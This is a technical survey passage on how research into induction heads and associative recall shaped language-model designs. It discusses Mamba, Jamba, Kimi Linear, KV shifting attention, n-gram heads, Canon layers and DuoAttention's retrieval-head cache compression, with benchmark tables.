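Mamba's designers had in fact tested it on induction. Earlier state space models used the same matrices at every step. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the update depend on the current token. In the version of its successor, Mamba-2, that *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes, the state is a matrix H and

Hₜ = aₜ Hₜ₋₁ + xₜ bₜᵀ

where xₜ is the new content, bₜ determines where in the state it goes, and aₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. All three depend on the input, so the model can store one token and skip the next.

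Two toy tasks motivated the change. The first, selective copying, requires a model to reproduce scattered tokens in order and leave out the filler between them. An older state space layer got 18 percent right, and a selective one got 97 percent. The second was the induction head task. Gu and Dao justified using it, as H3's designers had, by citing Olsson and colleagues' claim about in-context learning. Mamba was trained on sequences of 256 tokens and solved this task on sequences of a million tokens.

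That perfect score is weak evidence that a model can copy a passage when it doesn't know in advance which part it will need. A known marker comes right before the one token to recall, which makes the task resemble the easy version in *Repeat After Me*, where the key comes first.

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), from the same group as *Zoology*, introduced Based, a model designed explicitly for recall. The paper compared many kinds of layer and found a trade-off between keeping a model's state small and recalling well. Based combines exact attention over a short window of recent tokens with linear attention, which has a fixed-size state, over the whole text. Developers can enlarge the window and the state separately, and enlarging either improves recall but uses more memory.

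Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, turned such tests into a routine. Their suite, Mechanistic Architecture Design or MAD, has six tasks, each of which takes minutes to train:

- multi-query associative recall, the task from *Zoology*
- recall with keys and values that are several tokens long
- recall with irrelevant tokens between the pairs
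- selective copying
- compressing a sequence into one token, from which a small network must recover it
- memorizing pairs that stay the same throughout training

The team credited the idea to research on how transformers work internally. The compression task in particular comes directly from an interpretability finding that early layers gather information from several tokens onto one position so that later layers can decode it there.

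Poli and colleagues scored 21 small designs on MAD, giving all those without attention the same state size. Designs that combined attention with another kind of layer beat those with only one kind of layer by 8.1 percent on average. To see whether the scores carried over to real text, they trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Among successive versions of Hyena, those with higher MAD scores had lower perplexity. The relation was noisier across different families, and the memorization scores varied too little to predict perplexity.

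Experiments on language models, rather than the toy tasks, determined how much attention to include. For a given computing budget, perplexity was lowest when 25 percent of the layers were attention. Counting the memory a model needs as well lowered the best share to 10 percent. On text split into single bytes instead of tokens, even designs with no attention beat the transformer, so these results do not hold for every kind of data.

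### Jamba and the few-shot format

AI21 Labs, which developed the hybrid model Jamba, came closer than other hybrid developers to explaining its model's success by induction heads. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 52 billion parameters, four attention layers and 28 Mamba layers. The model's KV cache for 256,000 tokens takes 4 gigabytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for Mixtral, a transformer of similar size.

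The team settled the ratio by trial. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens, one attention layer in four and one in eight gave practically the same results, so they took the cheaper option. Both hybrids beat pure attention and pure Mamba, which were about equal in average loss. On three common tests, however, pure Mamba did much worse:

| Score | IMDB (film reviews) | QuAC (questions in dialogue) | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) |
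|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
| Mamba only | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

The Mamba model made errors on IMDB that average loss had not revealed. The demonstrations labeled each review "Positive" or "Negative", but the model often answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10". Such answers can be fair summaries of a review, so the model seems to have understood the text but missed the format set by the demonstrations.

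Lieber and colleagues suggested that pure Mamba has trouble learning from context because it has no attention heads that could become induction heads, citing Olsson and colleagues for the link between induction heads and in-context learning. In a hybrid model, they found 12 heads across all three attention layers that attended from the final colon of the prompt to the labels in the demonstrations. This fits the induction pattern, since each label had followed an earlier colon.

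They rightly called the evidence anecdotal, since they did not disable the heads to see whether the format errors returned. Yin and Steinhardt later found that few-shot accuracy in larger transformers depends mainly on function-vector heads. This is another reason for doubt, because the 12 heads in the hybrid could be induction heads, function-vector heads or both. In any case, the explanation came after the design, when benchmark scores had already favored a hybrid.

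AI21 later built a much larger model with the same design. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) describes a version with 398 billion parameters that can process 256,000 tokens on one machine with eight graphics processors.

### What current developers give as their reasons

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, presented a model with 48 billion parameters in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang et al., 2025). The model has one full-attention layer for every three layers of a new type, Kimi Delta Attention. The researchers kept full attention because retrieval from long contexts "remains the primary bottleneck for pure linear attention".

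The new layer is a refinement of linear attention, which stores its past in a matrix S. For each token, plain linear attention adds the product of value and key, vₜkₜᵀ, and a later query q reads the matrix by computing Sq. Because it only ever adds, similar keys interfere. If a key of length 1 already returns the value 3 and the model stores 5 under the same key, the key afterwards returns 8. The delta rule prevents this by writing only a correction:

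Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

Here Sₜ₋₁kₜ is what the matrix currently returns for the key, and βₜ sets the strength of the correction. With βₜ = 1, the key in the example returns 5. An earlier layer, Gated DeltaNet, also shrinks the whole matrix a little at each step, so old content fades. Kimi Delta Attention gives each of the key's 128 components its own rate of fading.

*Kimi Linear* tests the new layer on three toy tasks: reversing a random sequence, multi-query associative recall, and keeping track of 64 stacks of items. Two-layer models with the new layer did at least as well as those with Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Mamba-2 failed all three tasks. The team tried several learning rates for each task, which partly addresses Okpekpe and Orvieto's concern.

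For the share of attention they compared five ratios, with the same computing budget for each:

| Kimi Delta Attention layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Quality varied little with the ratio of other layers to full-attention layers. A ratio of three to one was barely better than one to one, but more efficient to run. Full attention in every layer was among the worst options, so in this test the hybrid was both better and more efficient.

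Interpretability influenced this design only indirectly, through the recall test from *Zoology*. Moonshot's team said they used the test because it correlates with language-modeling performance. Unlike H3's designers, they treated recall as an ability that a good layer should have, and they used perplexity to decide how much attention to keep.

In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls Kimi K3 "essentially a scaled-up production version" of that model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. Its predecessor, K2.5, used full attention in every layer. The public reasons for the change are about efficiency. When Kimi (2026) announced the model, it called the new layer an efficient foundation for scaling attention and did not mention induction or recall tests. LMSYS (2026), whose software serves the model, credits the hybrid design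 with making a million-token context practical.

codepointer works out the memory involved. The 24 attention layers add 27,648 bytes per token, or about 28 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used the same kind of attention, which already compresses its cache, the figure would be about 107 gigabytes. The fixed states add only about 0.2 gigabytes, but the model needs them from the first token, so below roughly 2,900 tokens the hybrid takes more memory than the alternative.

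The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3, which uses this layer, fourth among 580 models and first among those with downloadable weights. In K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, Moonshot kept the 69 delta layers and made the other 24 layers sparse, so that a learned component selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query to read.

Other developers have adopted the layer. Raschka lists it in GLM-5.3-Flash, and the Russian company Yandex uses it in an 80-billion-parameter model, again with one full-attention layer in four. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Yandex compared it with Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, and chose it for its loss and benchmark scores. Yandex also found that loss on held-out text poorly predicted how models would rank on benchmarks, much as Jamba's developers had found with pure Mamba.

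### In-context learning as gradient descent

A different theory of in-context learning is also connected to these layers. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues proposed that a transformer fits a small model to the examples in its prompt using gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks.

Their construction is short. Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden rule y = Wx, and then a new x. Gradient descent starts from W = 0 and moves W in the direction that most reduces the average squared error on the pairs. With step size η, the first step gives

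W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, so the prediction is Wx = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

This is exactly linear attention, with xᵢ as the keys, yᵢ as the values and x as the query. Each further layer can perform another step of gradient descent. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and η = 0.2, the predictions after one, two and three steps are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, which approach the right answer, 6. Small linear-attention models that von Oswald and colleagues trained on such problems made nearly the same predictions as gradient descent.

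The two accounts overlap. The construction needs each xᵢ and its yᵢ in the same token, but ordinary text has them in neighboring tokens, so an earlier layer must combine them, as a previous-token head does. Von Oswald and colleagues presented the induction head as a special case of their mechanism.

It is doubtful that real language models work this way. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically to learn from context, and that the constructed weights don't resemble those of real models. They also compared prompting with actual gradient descent on the same demonstrations in Llama 7B. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the demonstrations.

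*Kimi Linear* describes the delta rule as gradient descent one token at a time, but delta-rule layers predate this theory. Widrow and Hoff published the rule in 1960 as a way to train simple networks. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber brought it into linear attention in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), a year before the paper by von Oswald and colleagues. The objections to the theory don't affect these layers, because a delta-rule layer takes a gradient step by definition, whether or not ordinary transformers do.

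One layer does come from the theory. In *MesaNet* (2025), von Oswald and colleagues replaced the single corrective step with a full solution. At every token, their layer finds the matrix that best fits all the earlier keys and values together. An example with two overlapping keys illustrates the difference. Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. The model stores the value 1 under the first key and then 0 under the second:

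| Value returned for | Linear attention | Delta rule (β = 1) | Best fit to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key (should be 1) | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Second key (should be 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The delta rule gets the newest pair right but damages the older one, while the best fit keeps both. Finding the best fit requires solving a system of equations for each token, which adds computation during generation. In tests of models with up to about a billion parameters, MesaNet had lower perplexity than earlier recurrent designs and did better on benchmarks, especially those that depend on long contexts. Jamba, Qwen3-Next, Yandex's model and the Kimi models all use updates that require less computation.

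## Building the look-back at the previous token into the layer

In an ordinary transformer, induction takes two layers, because an earlier head must first record at each position which token came before it. That step doesn't require a head's ability to read from anywhere in the text, so several groups have built a method that takes less computation into the layer, usually by mixing each token with its immediate neighbors. Many released models now include some version of this step, and some of its designers started from a description of the induction circuit.

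### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues made the change first, to test their own theory. If induction heads cause most in-context learning, then making them easier to form should bring in-context learning forward in training, and one-layer models should acquire it too. They replaced the key at position j with a blend of that key and the one before it:

k̂ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s, a number between 0 and 1. When s is near 0, the key at a position represents the preceding token while the value still represents the token itself, which is enough for an induction head to work.

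With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. If induction heads had been only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should still have happened at the same point in training as before. Olsson and colleagues rated this as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, which might rely on other mechanisms later in training.

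### KV shifting attention

Two years later a team at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, turned nearly the same change into a design for better models. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, blended the values as well as the keys:

K̂ = α₁K + α₂ Shift(K)
V̂ = β₁V + β₂ Shift(V)

Shift moves everything one position later, so position i receives what belonged to position i − 1. Attention then works as usual, with K̂ and V̂ in place of K and V. The change adds only four learned parameters, α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂, for each set of keys and values. At the start of training, α₁ is a random number between 0 and 1 and α₂ is 1 − α₁, and β₁ and β₂ are set the same way.

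The earlier string, A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, should continue with 3. In the extreme cases, each key and each value describes either its own token or the previous one. The table lists what a head at the final C would copy in each case. The last column shows how many sets of keys and values in a trained 2.9-billion-parameter model leaned each way, judged by which number in each pair was larger.

| Key describes | Value describes | Positions that match C | Token copied | Sets in the trained model |
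|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | Own token | 3 and 9 | C | 50 |
| Previous token | Own token | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Own token | Previous token | 3 and 9 | 2 and 1, mixed | 9 |
| Previous token | Previous token | 4 | C | 52 |

Shifting the key but not the value lets a single layer perform induction. The key at position 4 encodes the C at position 3, so the query for C matches it, and the value at position 4 is still 3.

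Xu and colleagues proved that one such layer can perform induction exactly, with vectors half as wide as in a known two-layer construction. The ordinary circuit needs wider vectors because each position has to store the preceding token along with its own, whether or not it is needed for the next prediction. In a toy test with 8,000 different tokens, one layer with shifting learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Shifting made no difference on a control task that required only memorizing fixed three-token sequences, with no lookup in the context.

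For the test on real text, the team trained pairs of models on the company's private data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model and training tokens | Ordinary attention | KV shifting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9B, 340 billion | 32.48 | 36.46 | 3.98 |
| 2.9B, 420 billion | 34.08 | 36.55 | 2.47 |
| 2.9B, 500 billion | 36.45 | 38.57 | 2.12 |
| 19B, 160 billion | 36.43 | 37.74 | 1.31 |
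| 19B, 180 billion | 36.83 | 37.74 | 0.91 |
| 19B, 200 billion | 38.06 | 38.83 | 0.77 |

Shifting was ahead at every checkpoint, but its lead shrank each time, so it may mostly help a model learn sooner. Xu and colleagues tentatively argue that some advantage would remain after full training. They ran most experiments only once, and individual scores fluctuate. The ordinary 2.9-billion-parameter model gained seven points on one benchmark over its last 80 billion tokens, so a lead of 0.77 points from one pair of runs is weak evidence. The result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model is more reliable because they trained it with five random seeds, and the version with shifting had the lower training loss each time.

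It is less clear that induction is the reason. At a very high learning rate, training broke down in all five runs with ordinary attention and in none with shifting. Xu and colleagues suggest that blending neighboring keys and values makes optimization smoother. They suggest this partly explains why the lead was larger at 2.9 billion parameters than at 19 billion, where the learning rate was a quarter as high.

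The counts in the first table also raise doubts. Random starting values would put about 32 of the 128 sets in each row. By the end of training, only 17 were in the row for induction, the arrangement that inspired the design. Most of the others had moved during training to the two rows where key and value describe the same token. Seventeen could still be enough, since the ordinary billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues studied had only 12 heads with high induction scores.

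### Testing the in-context learning explanation

Xu and colleagues concluded that shifting improves both in-context learning and the learning of facts. This conclusion can be checked against their scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, because they tested the 2.9-billion-parameter models in three ways.

| MMLU format | Ordinary attention | KV shifting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, options not listed | 30.41 | 32.17 | 1.76 |
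| No demonstrations, options listed | 33.14 | 37.13 | 3.99 |
| Five demonstrations, options listed | 37.26 | 40.88 | 3.62 |

Five demonstrations added 4.1 points for the ordinary model and 3.8 for the one with shifting, which slightly narrowed the latter's lead. Better few-shot learning should have widened that lead, so it doesn't explain the gain from shifting. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends little on induction heads.

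In-context learning, in the broad sense of using any information in the prompt, may explain part of the gain. When the prompt lists the options, the model must connect each letter with the text beside it, and shifting makes such local links easier. Without the listed options, the gain was less than half as large. Xu and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format may favor their design. But these results come from one pair of models, and a two-point difference between gains could easily be noise.

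### Hard-wired n-gram heads

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, built the whole lookup, including the matching, into a layer. They had trained ten kinds of model on a task where each prompt contained strings generated by a new set of random rules, and the model had to continue by the same rules. Transformers needed far less training data than recurrent and convolutional models.

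To find out why, the researchers examined an eight-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, so together they could supply every position with information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then matched the two most recent tokens to earlier occurrences, so if the input ended in "nh", it attended to whatever had followed "nh" before. Jelassi and colleagues had inferred this kind of multi-token matching from copying errors, and the researchers now observed it in the attention weights.

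An n-gram is a run of n tokens. The team's n-gram head follows a fixed rule: at position t, it finds the set M of all positions that came right after an earlier copy of the last n tokens. It then computes

outputₜ = W₁hₜ + W₂ · (average of hⱼ over all j in M)

where h is the vector that the layer receives at each position. The model learns W₁ and W₂, which determine how it uses the retrieved content, but it doesn't learn where to look. With n = 1 this is a plain induction head.

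Gated linear attention (GLA) is a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state. On the rule-learning task, a GLA model got 52.6 percent of tokens right. Adding an n-gram head with n = 1 raised this to 81.9 percent, and adding heads with n = 1, 2 and 3 raised it to 94.6 percent, slightly above the transformer's 92.6 percent. The researchers then trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text, replacing two layers with n-gram heads and keeping the number of parameters the same.

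| Perplexity | Without n-gram heads | With n = 1, 2 and 3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Llama design) | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
| RetNet (recurrent) | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA (recurrent) | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |

For GLA, heads with n = 1 alone reduced perplexity by only 0.7 percent. Most of GLA's benefit came from matching longer runs, the behavior the researchers had found in the trained transformer.

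The transformer gained the most, which is surprising because it can form such heads without help. It may have had too little training to do so. It was trained on seven billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, compared with more than 170 per parameter for Baichuan's 2.9-billion-parameter models. A fixed rule spares the model some learning, and that advantage could shrink in a longer run. The experiment covered only one model size and one length of training.

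Trained heads can also give some weight to partial matches, as D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) showed for a two-layer induction circuit in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. In a simple version of their formula, each matching token multiplies a position's weight by e^β, where the model learns β. Suppose the last two tokens have occurred together once before, followed by x, and ten other places match only one of them, each followed by y. With β = 2, the exact match has weight e⁴ ≈ 55 and the ten partial matches have 10e² ≈ 74, so y is the likelier prediction. With β = 4, x gets about 85 percent of the total weight. Transformers trained on synthetic sequences learned to balance exact and partial matches in this way, much as older statistical language models did. Akyürek's hard-wired heads, by contrast, accept only exact matches of a given length, and the rest of the network has to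 combine their outputs.

### How Mamba remembers pairs

The recurrent layers in recent models already contain a look-back of their own. Mamba and many later designs pass their input through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens just before it. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, tested what it contributes. (This is a different Arora from the lead author of *Zoology*.)

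They trained small models on associative recall with 32 pairs, one query and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. To trace how each model found the answer, they changed the relevant key in the prompt, which made the model fail. They then restored the original vector at one position in the second layer's input and checked whether the model recovered the answer. If it recovered when they restored the value's position, the first layer had written the key there, as in ordinary induction. Recovery at the query's position means the first layer had already completed the lookup.

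| Design | Probability of the right answer (best width, %) | Position at which the answer recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | Value |
| Based | 98.9 | Value |
| Mamba | 90.3 | Query |
| DeltaNet | 85.3 | Query |
| Hyena | 29.9 | Query |
| H3 | 1.8 | Did not learn the task |

Mamba performs the intermediate step with the short convolution in its first layer, just before the state space part of that layer does the retrieval. It therefore does in one layer what takes attention two. Mamba had at first seemed to skip the intermediate step, but further tests inside the layer revealed it. In nine of the ten versions that had learned the task, the convolution carried information about the key to the position of the next key, one place beyond the value.

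The convolution was essential. Mamba failed when its convolution was one token wide, which allows no look-back, and succeeded when it was two tokens wide. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, also failed when the researchers replaced the short convolutions with a long one. But a short convolution isn't enough by itself, since Hyena has one too. H3 did worst, even though it has a shift designed for looking back and had scored perfectly on its designers' own test, which used a much smaller vocabulary.

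In a second task, keys and values were related through a tree structure and could be several tokens apart. Mamba learned this task even without its short convolution by forming a two-layer induction mechanism like a transformer's, and it gave the right answer a probability of 93.4 percent. Mamba therefore seems to need a built-in look-back only when the key and value are next to each other. These were small models trained on artificial data, so the results don't show how much a large language model depends on the convolution.

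### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, took the short convolution out of the recurrent layers and tried it throughout the network, including in ordinary transformers. The resulting Canon layer, named after the musical form in which a melody repeats after a delay, computes

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

where each w is a learned vector and ⊙ again multiplies number by number. The full version uses it at four places in every block: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward part, and inside that part.

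Allen-Zhu uses the two-step recall problem to introduce the Canon layer, and says that using attention to pass information to a neighboring token is like shooting a bird with a cannon. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of 128 numbers, but 16 numbers were enough with Canon or a second transformer layer.

Most of the evidence in this first study came from artificial tasks that models with under 100 million parameters can learn. In one, the prompt gives a scrambled list of links from one item to the next, and the model must name the item several links ahead without writing out the steps. An ordinary transformer had almost zero accuracy at four links, while one with Canon layers exceeded 50 percent at eight. Gains on other tasks were smaller, such as 10 to 15 percent more facts stored in the weights.

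Induction accounts for little of Canon's benefit, though the recall problem was a good reason to try the layer. When Allen-Zhu used Canon in the first block alone, where it would replace the previous-token head, the model recovered only a small fraction of the gain on multi-step tasks. Canon also helped when each link was 10 to 14 tokens long, far more than its window of four, and even fixed random weights worked well. Allen-Zhu attributes the benefit to the layer making deep tasks easier to learn in stages, from one-link questions to longer chains.

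The first study was inconclusive on real text. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the random seed could move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, enough to hide any gain for an ordinary transformer.

### Canon layers in larger models

A later part of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports 64 much longer training runs. Sixteen compare a Llama-style transformer with and without Canon layers. Each pair used the same data in the same order, and each version used its two best learning rates. The first number in each table cell is for the ordinary model, and the second is for the model with Canon.

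| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 36.0 → 45.3 |
| 1.3B, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 34.1 → 43.7 |
| 3B, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 42.4 → 49.4 |
| 8B, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 51.3 → 55.3 |

On the 13-benchmark average, the worst run with Canon beat the best run without it in every setting. This is much stronger evidence than Baichuan's single runs, although the gains are modest. They are largest on BabiLong, where models must use the prompt to answer questions about facts scattered through irrelevant text. The 13 benchmarks, which include MMLU, were run without demonstrations, so they don't measure few-shot learning.

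At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score after training on about 28 percent fewer tokens, and at 3 billion after 32 percent fewer. Canon adds less than 0.2 percent to the number of parameters, but a simple implementation slowed each training step by about 13 percent, so reaching the same score took roughly 20 percent less time. A faster implementation reduced the slowdown to between 2 and 3 percent in a test on a 4-billion-parameter model.

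The Canon models also differed in how they encode position. Transformers usually do this by rotating parts of the query and key vectors, which helps attention find nearby tokens. Because Canon does some of that work, Allen-Zhu rotated only a quarter of each vector in the Canon models. The large runs didn't test the two changes separately, so the gains in the table are the combined effect of both. In the smaller study, Canon helped with full rotation too.

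The position encoding probably matters for the most dramatic result. Allen-Zhu gave models five statements about people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for the first person's year. With about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters rose from 39.8 percent to 93.1 percent. A prompt that long can slightly exceed the 4,096 tokens that the models had seen in training, and full rotary position encoding often works badly beyond the training length. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, both of the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored above 97 percent.

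The other 48 runs used recurrent models that already had one short convolution, and tested adding Canon at the remaining three places. Even with convolutions in all four places, these models couldn't retrieve reliably. When the input included 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best 8-billion-parameter model gave the right birth year 68.2 percent of the time. Each layer's state had ample room for five names and years, so Allen-Zhu suspects that these models are slow to learn to retain a fact while processing other text. A look-back at the previous token helps a model form a pair but not retain it, which may be why hybrid models still need some attention.

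These runs also cast doubt on the value of the delta rule, which Gated DeltaNet adds to plain gated linear attention (GLA). Gated DeltaNet led GLA on the 13-benchmark average at every size without Canon layers, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other when both had them. Gated DeltaNet did keep a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu concludes that on standard benchmarks, the delta rule may do little more than mix neighboring tokens. The delta rule gave no consistent advantage on the birth-year test either.

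The large gain in multi-step reasoning did not carry over to real text. Each prompt gave three pairs of facts, such as that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. Nearly all the models did no better than chance at giving Bob's birth year. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, scoring about 50 percent where guessing gives 33, and most of that advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of unrelated text.

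### Whether the idea needed interpretability

People had found the same operation in other ways. Primer, a transformer variant that Google researchers found by automated search, applies a short convolution to queries, keys and values. It appeared in September 2021, three months before Anthropic's first description of induction heads. RWKV, a recurrent design, mixes each token with its predecessor before the main computation. Xu and colleagues also list earlier models for images, video and speech that mix neighboring positions.

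Allen-Zhu traces Canon to his own earlier experiment, in which simply averaging recent tokens worked surprisingly well on artificial grammars, and to the short convolutions in Mamba and GLA. Those convolutions go back to the shift in H3, which H3's designers based on the induction-head work. Allen-Zhu noticed Primer only after releasing the first version of his paper.

Other researchers had reached this idea without interpretability, but Baichuan's team started from the induction circuit and cite it as their reason for separating keys from values. Interpretability contributed more to the n-gram heads than to any other design here, because the researchers built into a layer what they had just seen a trained model do. Matching longer runs of tokens helped more than plain induction.

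In practice, people use the short convolution, which is built into the Mamba and Gated DeltaNet layers of hybrid models such as Jamba, Falcon-H1 and Qwen3-Next. According to Allen-Zhu, two large open models have since added short convolutions alongside attention: Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, and Marin 535B-A23B. Inkling applies them to keys and values, much as KV shifting does. Marin applies them to keys but not values, which is close to Olsson and colleagues' 2022 experiment. Both models also mix neighboring tokens in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. They came after Canon's release, but that alone doesn't show where their developers got the idea.

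## Retrieval heads and cheaper long-context inference

Hybrid models save memory because their developers replace most of the attention layers before training. Research on retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from far back in a long text, suggested a way to save memory in existing transformers. If only a few heads read distant tokens, the software that runs the model can delete those tokens' keys and values for the other heads.

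### Finding the heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. The tester hides a sentence (the needle), such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long text on other subjects, then asks the model a question that only this sentence answers.

Each time the model wrote a token of the answer, Wu and colleagues checked which earlier token each head attended to most. If that token lay in the needle and was the same as the one the model was writing, they credited the head with copying it. A head's score on one test is

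retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head.

Only 3 to 6 percent of heads in models from four families qualified as retrieval heads, and 45 to 73 percent never copied anything. Later training hardly changed which heads qualified. A base model's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those of its fine-tuned or extended versions, but below 0.1 with those of models from other families.

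The work on induction heads inspired the search for retrieval heads, and the two kinds may overlap. The retrieval score measures which token a head copies but not how the head located it, so an induction head could qualify as a retrieval head. For example, once the model has written "Dolores", an induction head attends to "Park", the token that follows "Dolores" in the needle.

To test whether the heads mattered, Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 with the highest scores, about 5 percent of the total. Every model's score on the needle test fell below 50, while disabling random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest heads were disabled, a model might recall the sandwich but not the park. When more were disabled, it gave fluent but false answers. Disabling retrieval heads also hurt answers to questions about recent news articles, reducing a measure of overlap with the right answer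 by 9.2 and 23.1 percent in two settings. On math and exam questions, it hurt performance when the model reasoned step by step, which requires looking back at the question, but had almost no effect when the model answered directly.

Wu and colleagues suggested that developers might delete most of the cache belonging to the other heads, and left the experiment to others.

### What the cache costs

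Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, can read 128,000 tokens. It has 32 layers with eight sets of keys and values each, and every key and value is a vector of 128 numbers at two bytes per number. Each token therefore adds

2 (key and value) × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

to the KV cache, which comes to 16.8 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. If only a quarter of the 256 sets keep every token, they need 4.2 gigabytes. Should the rest keep 320 tokens each, as in the method described next, they add just 0.03 gigabytes. On a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, of which the model's weights take 16, there is room for three full caches or 15 reduced ones, before other overheads.

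Meta had already made a similar memory saving in Llama 3.1 8B by having four attention heads share each set of keys and values. In the older Llama 2 7B, every head has its own set, so the same calculation gives 67.1 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens.

### DuoAttention

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) turned the suggestion into a working method. Two of the researchers had also worked on the retrieval-head paper. The method keeps the full cache for retrieval heads. For all other heads, called streaming heads, it keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The first tokens matter because many heads place a lot of weight on them whatever they contain, and dropping them makes generation unstable.

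To sort the heads, Xiao and colleagues attached a gate α, a number between 0 and 1, to each set of keys and values:

output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × streaming attention

Every gate starts at 1, so the model at first behaves normally. The training texts are long passages from books with ten random passkeys of 32 words each at random places, and the model has to repeat the passkeys at the end. Training then adjusts the gates to minimize

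squared change in the model's final hidden states + 0.05 × sum of all gates

where the first term counts only the tokens of the passkeys. The second term pushes every gate toward 0. The first keeps a gate high if lowering it would change what the model computes while repeating a passkey. The model's own weights stay fixed, so for Llama 3 8B this means learning 256 numbers, and 2,000 training steps take a few hours on eight graphics processors.

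After training, the developer ranks the heads by their gate values and chooses a cutoff. Heads above it keep the full cache, and heads below it become streaming heads. In the main long-text tests, streaming heads kept the first 64 tokens and the last 256. Llama 2 7B worked well with a full cache for a quarter of its heads, but Llama 3 8B needed one for half.

| Largest improvement over full attention | Llama 2 7B, 25% of heads full | Llama 3 8B, 50% of heads full |
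|---|---|---|
| Memory during generation | 2.55 times less | 1.67 times less |
| Speed of generation | 2.18 times as fast | 1.50 times as fast |
| Speed of reading the prompt | 1.73 times as fast | 1.63 times as fast |

Total memory falls by less than the cache does because the weights take up as much room as before.

Accuracy barely fell at these settings. A long-context version of Llama 3 8B found needles in texts of up to about a million tokens, and both models did about as well as with full attention on most tasks in LongBench, a set of tests on long documents. On short tasks, Llama 3 70B with half its cache scored 79.35 percent on MMLU and 47.1 percent on a programming test, compared with 79.38 and 47.9 percent with the full cache. Three other compression methods using the same amount of memory scored between 5.6 and 36.1 percent on the programming test.

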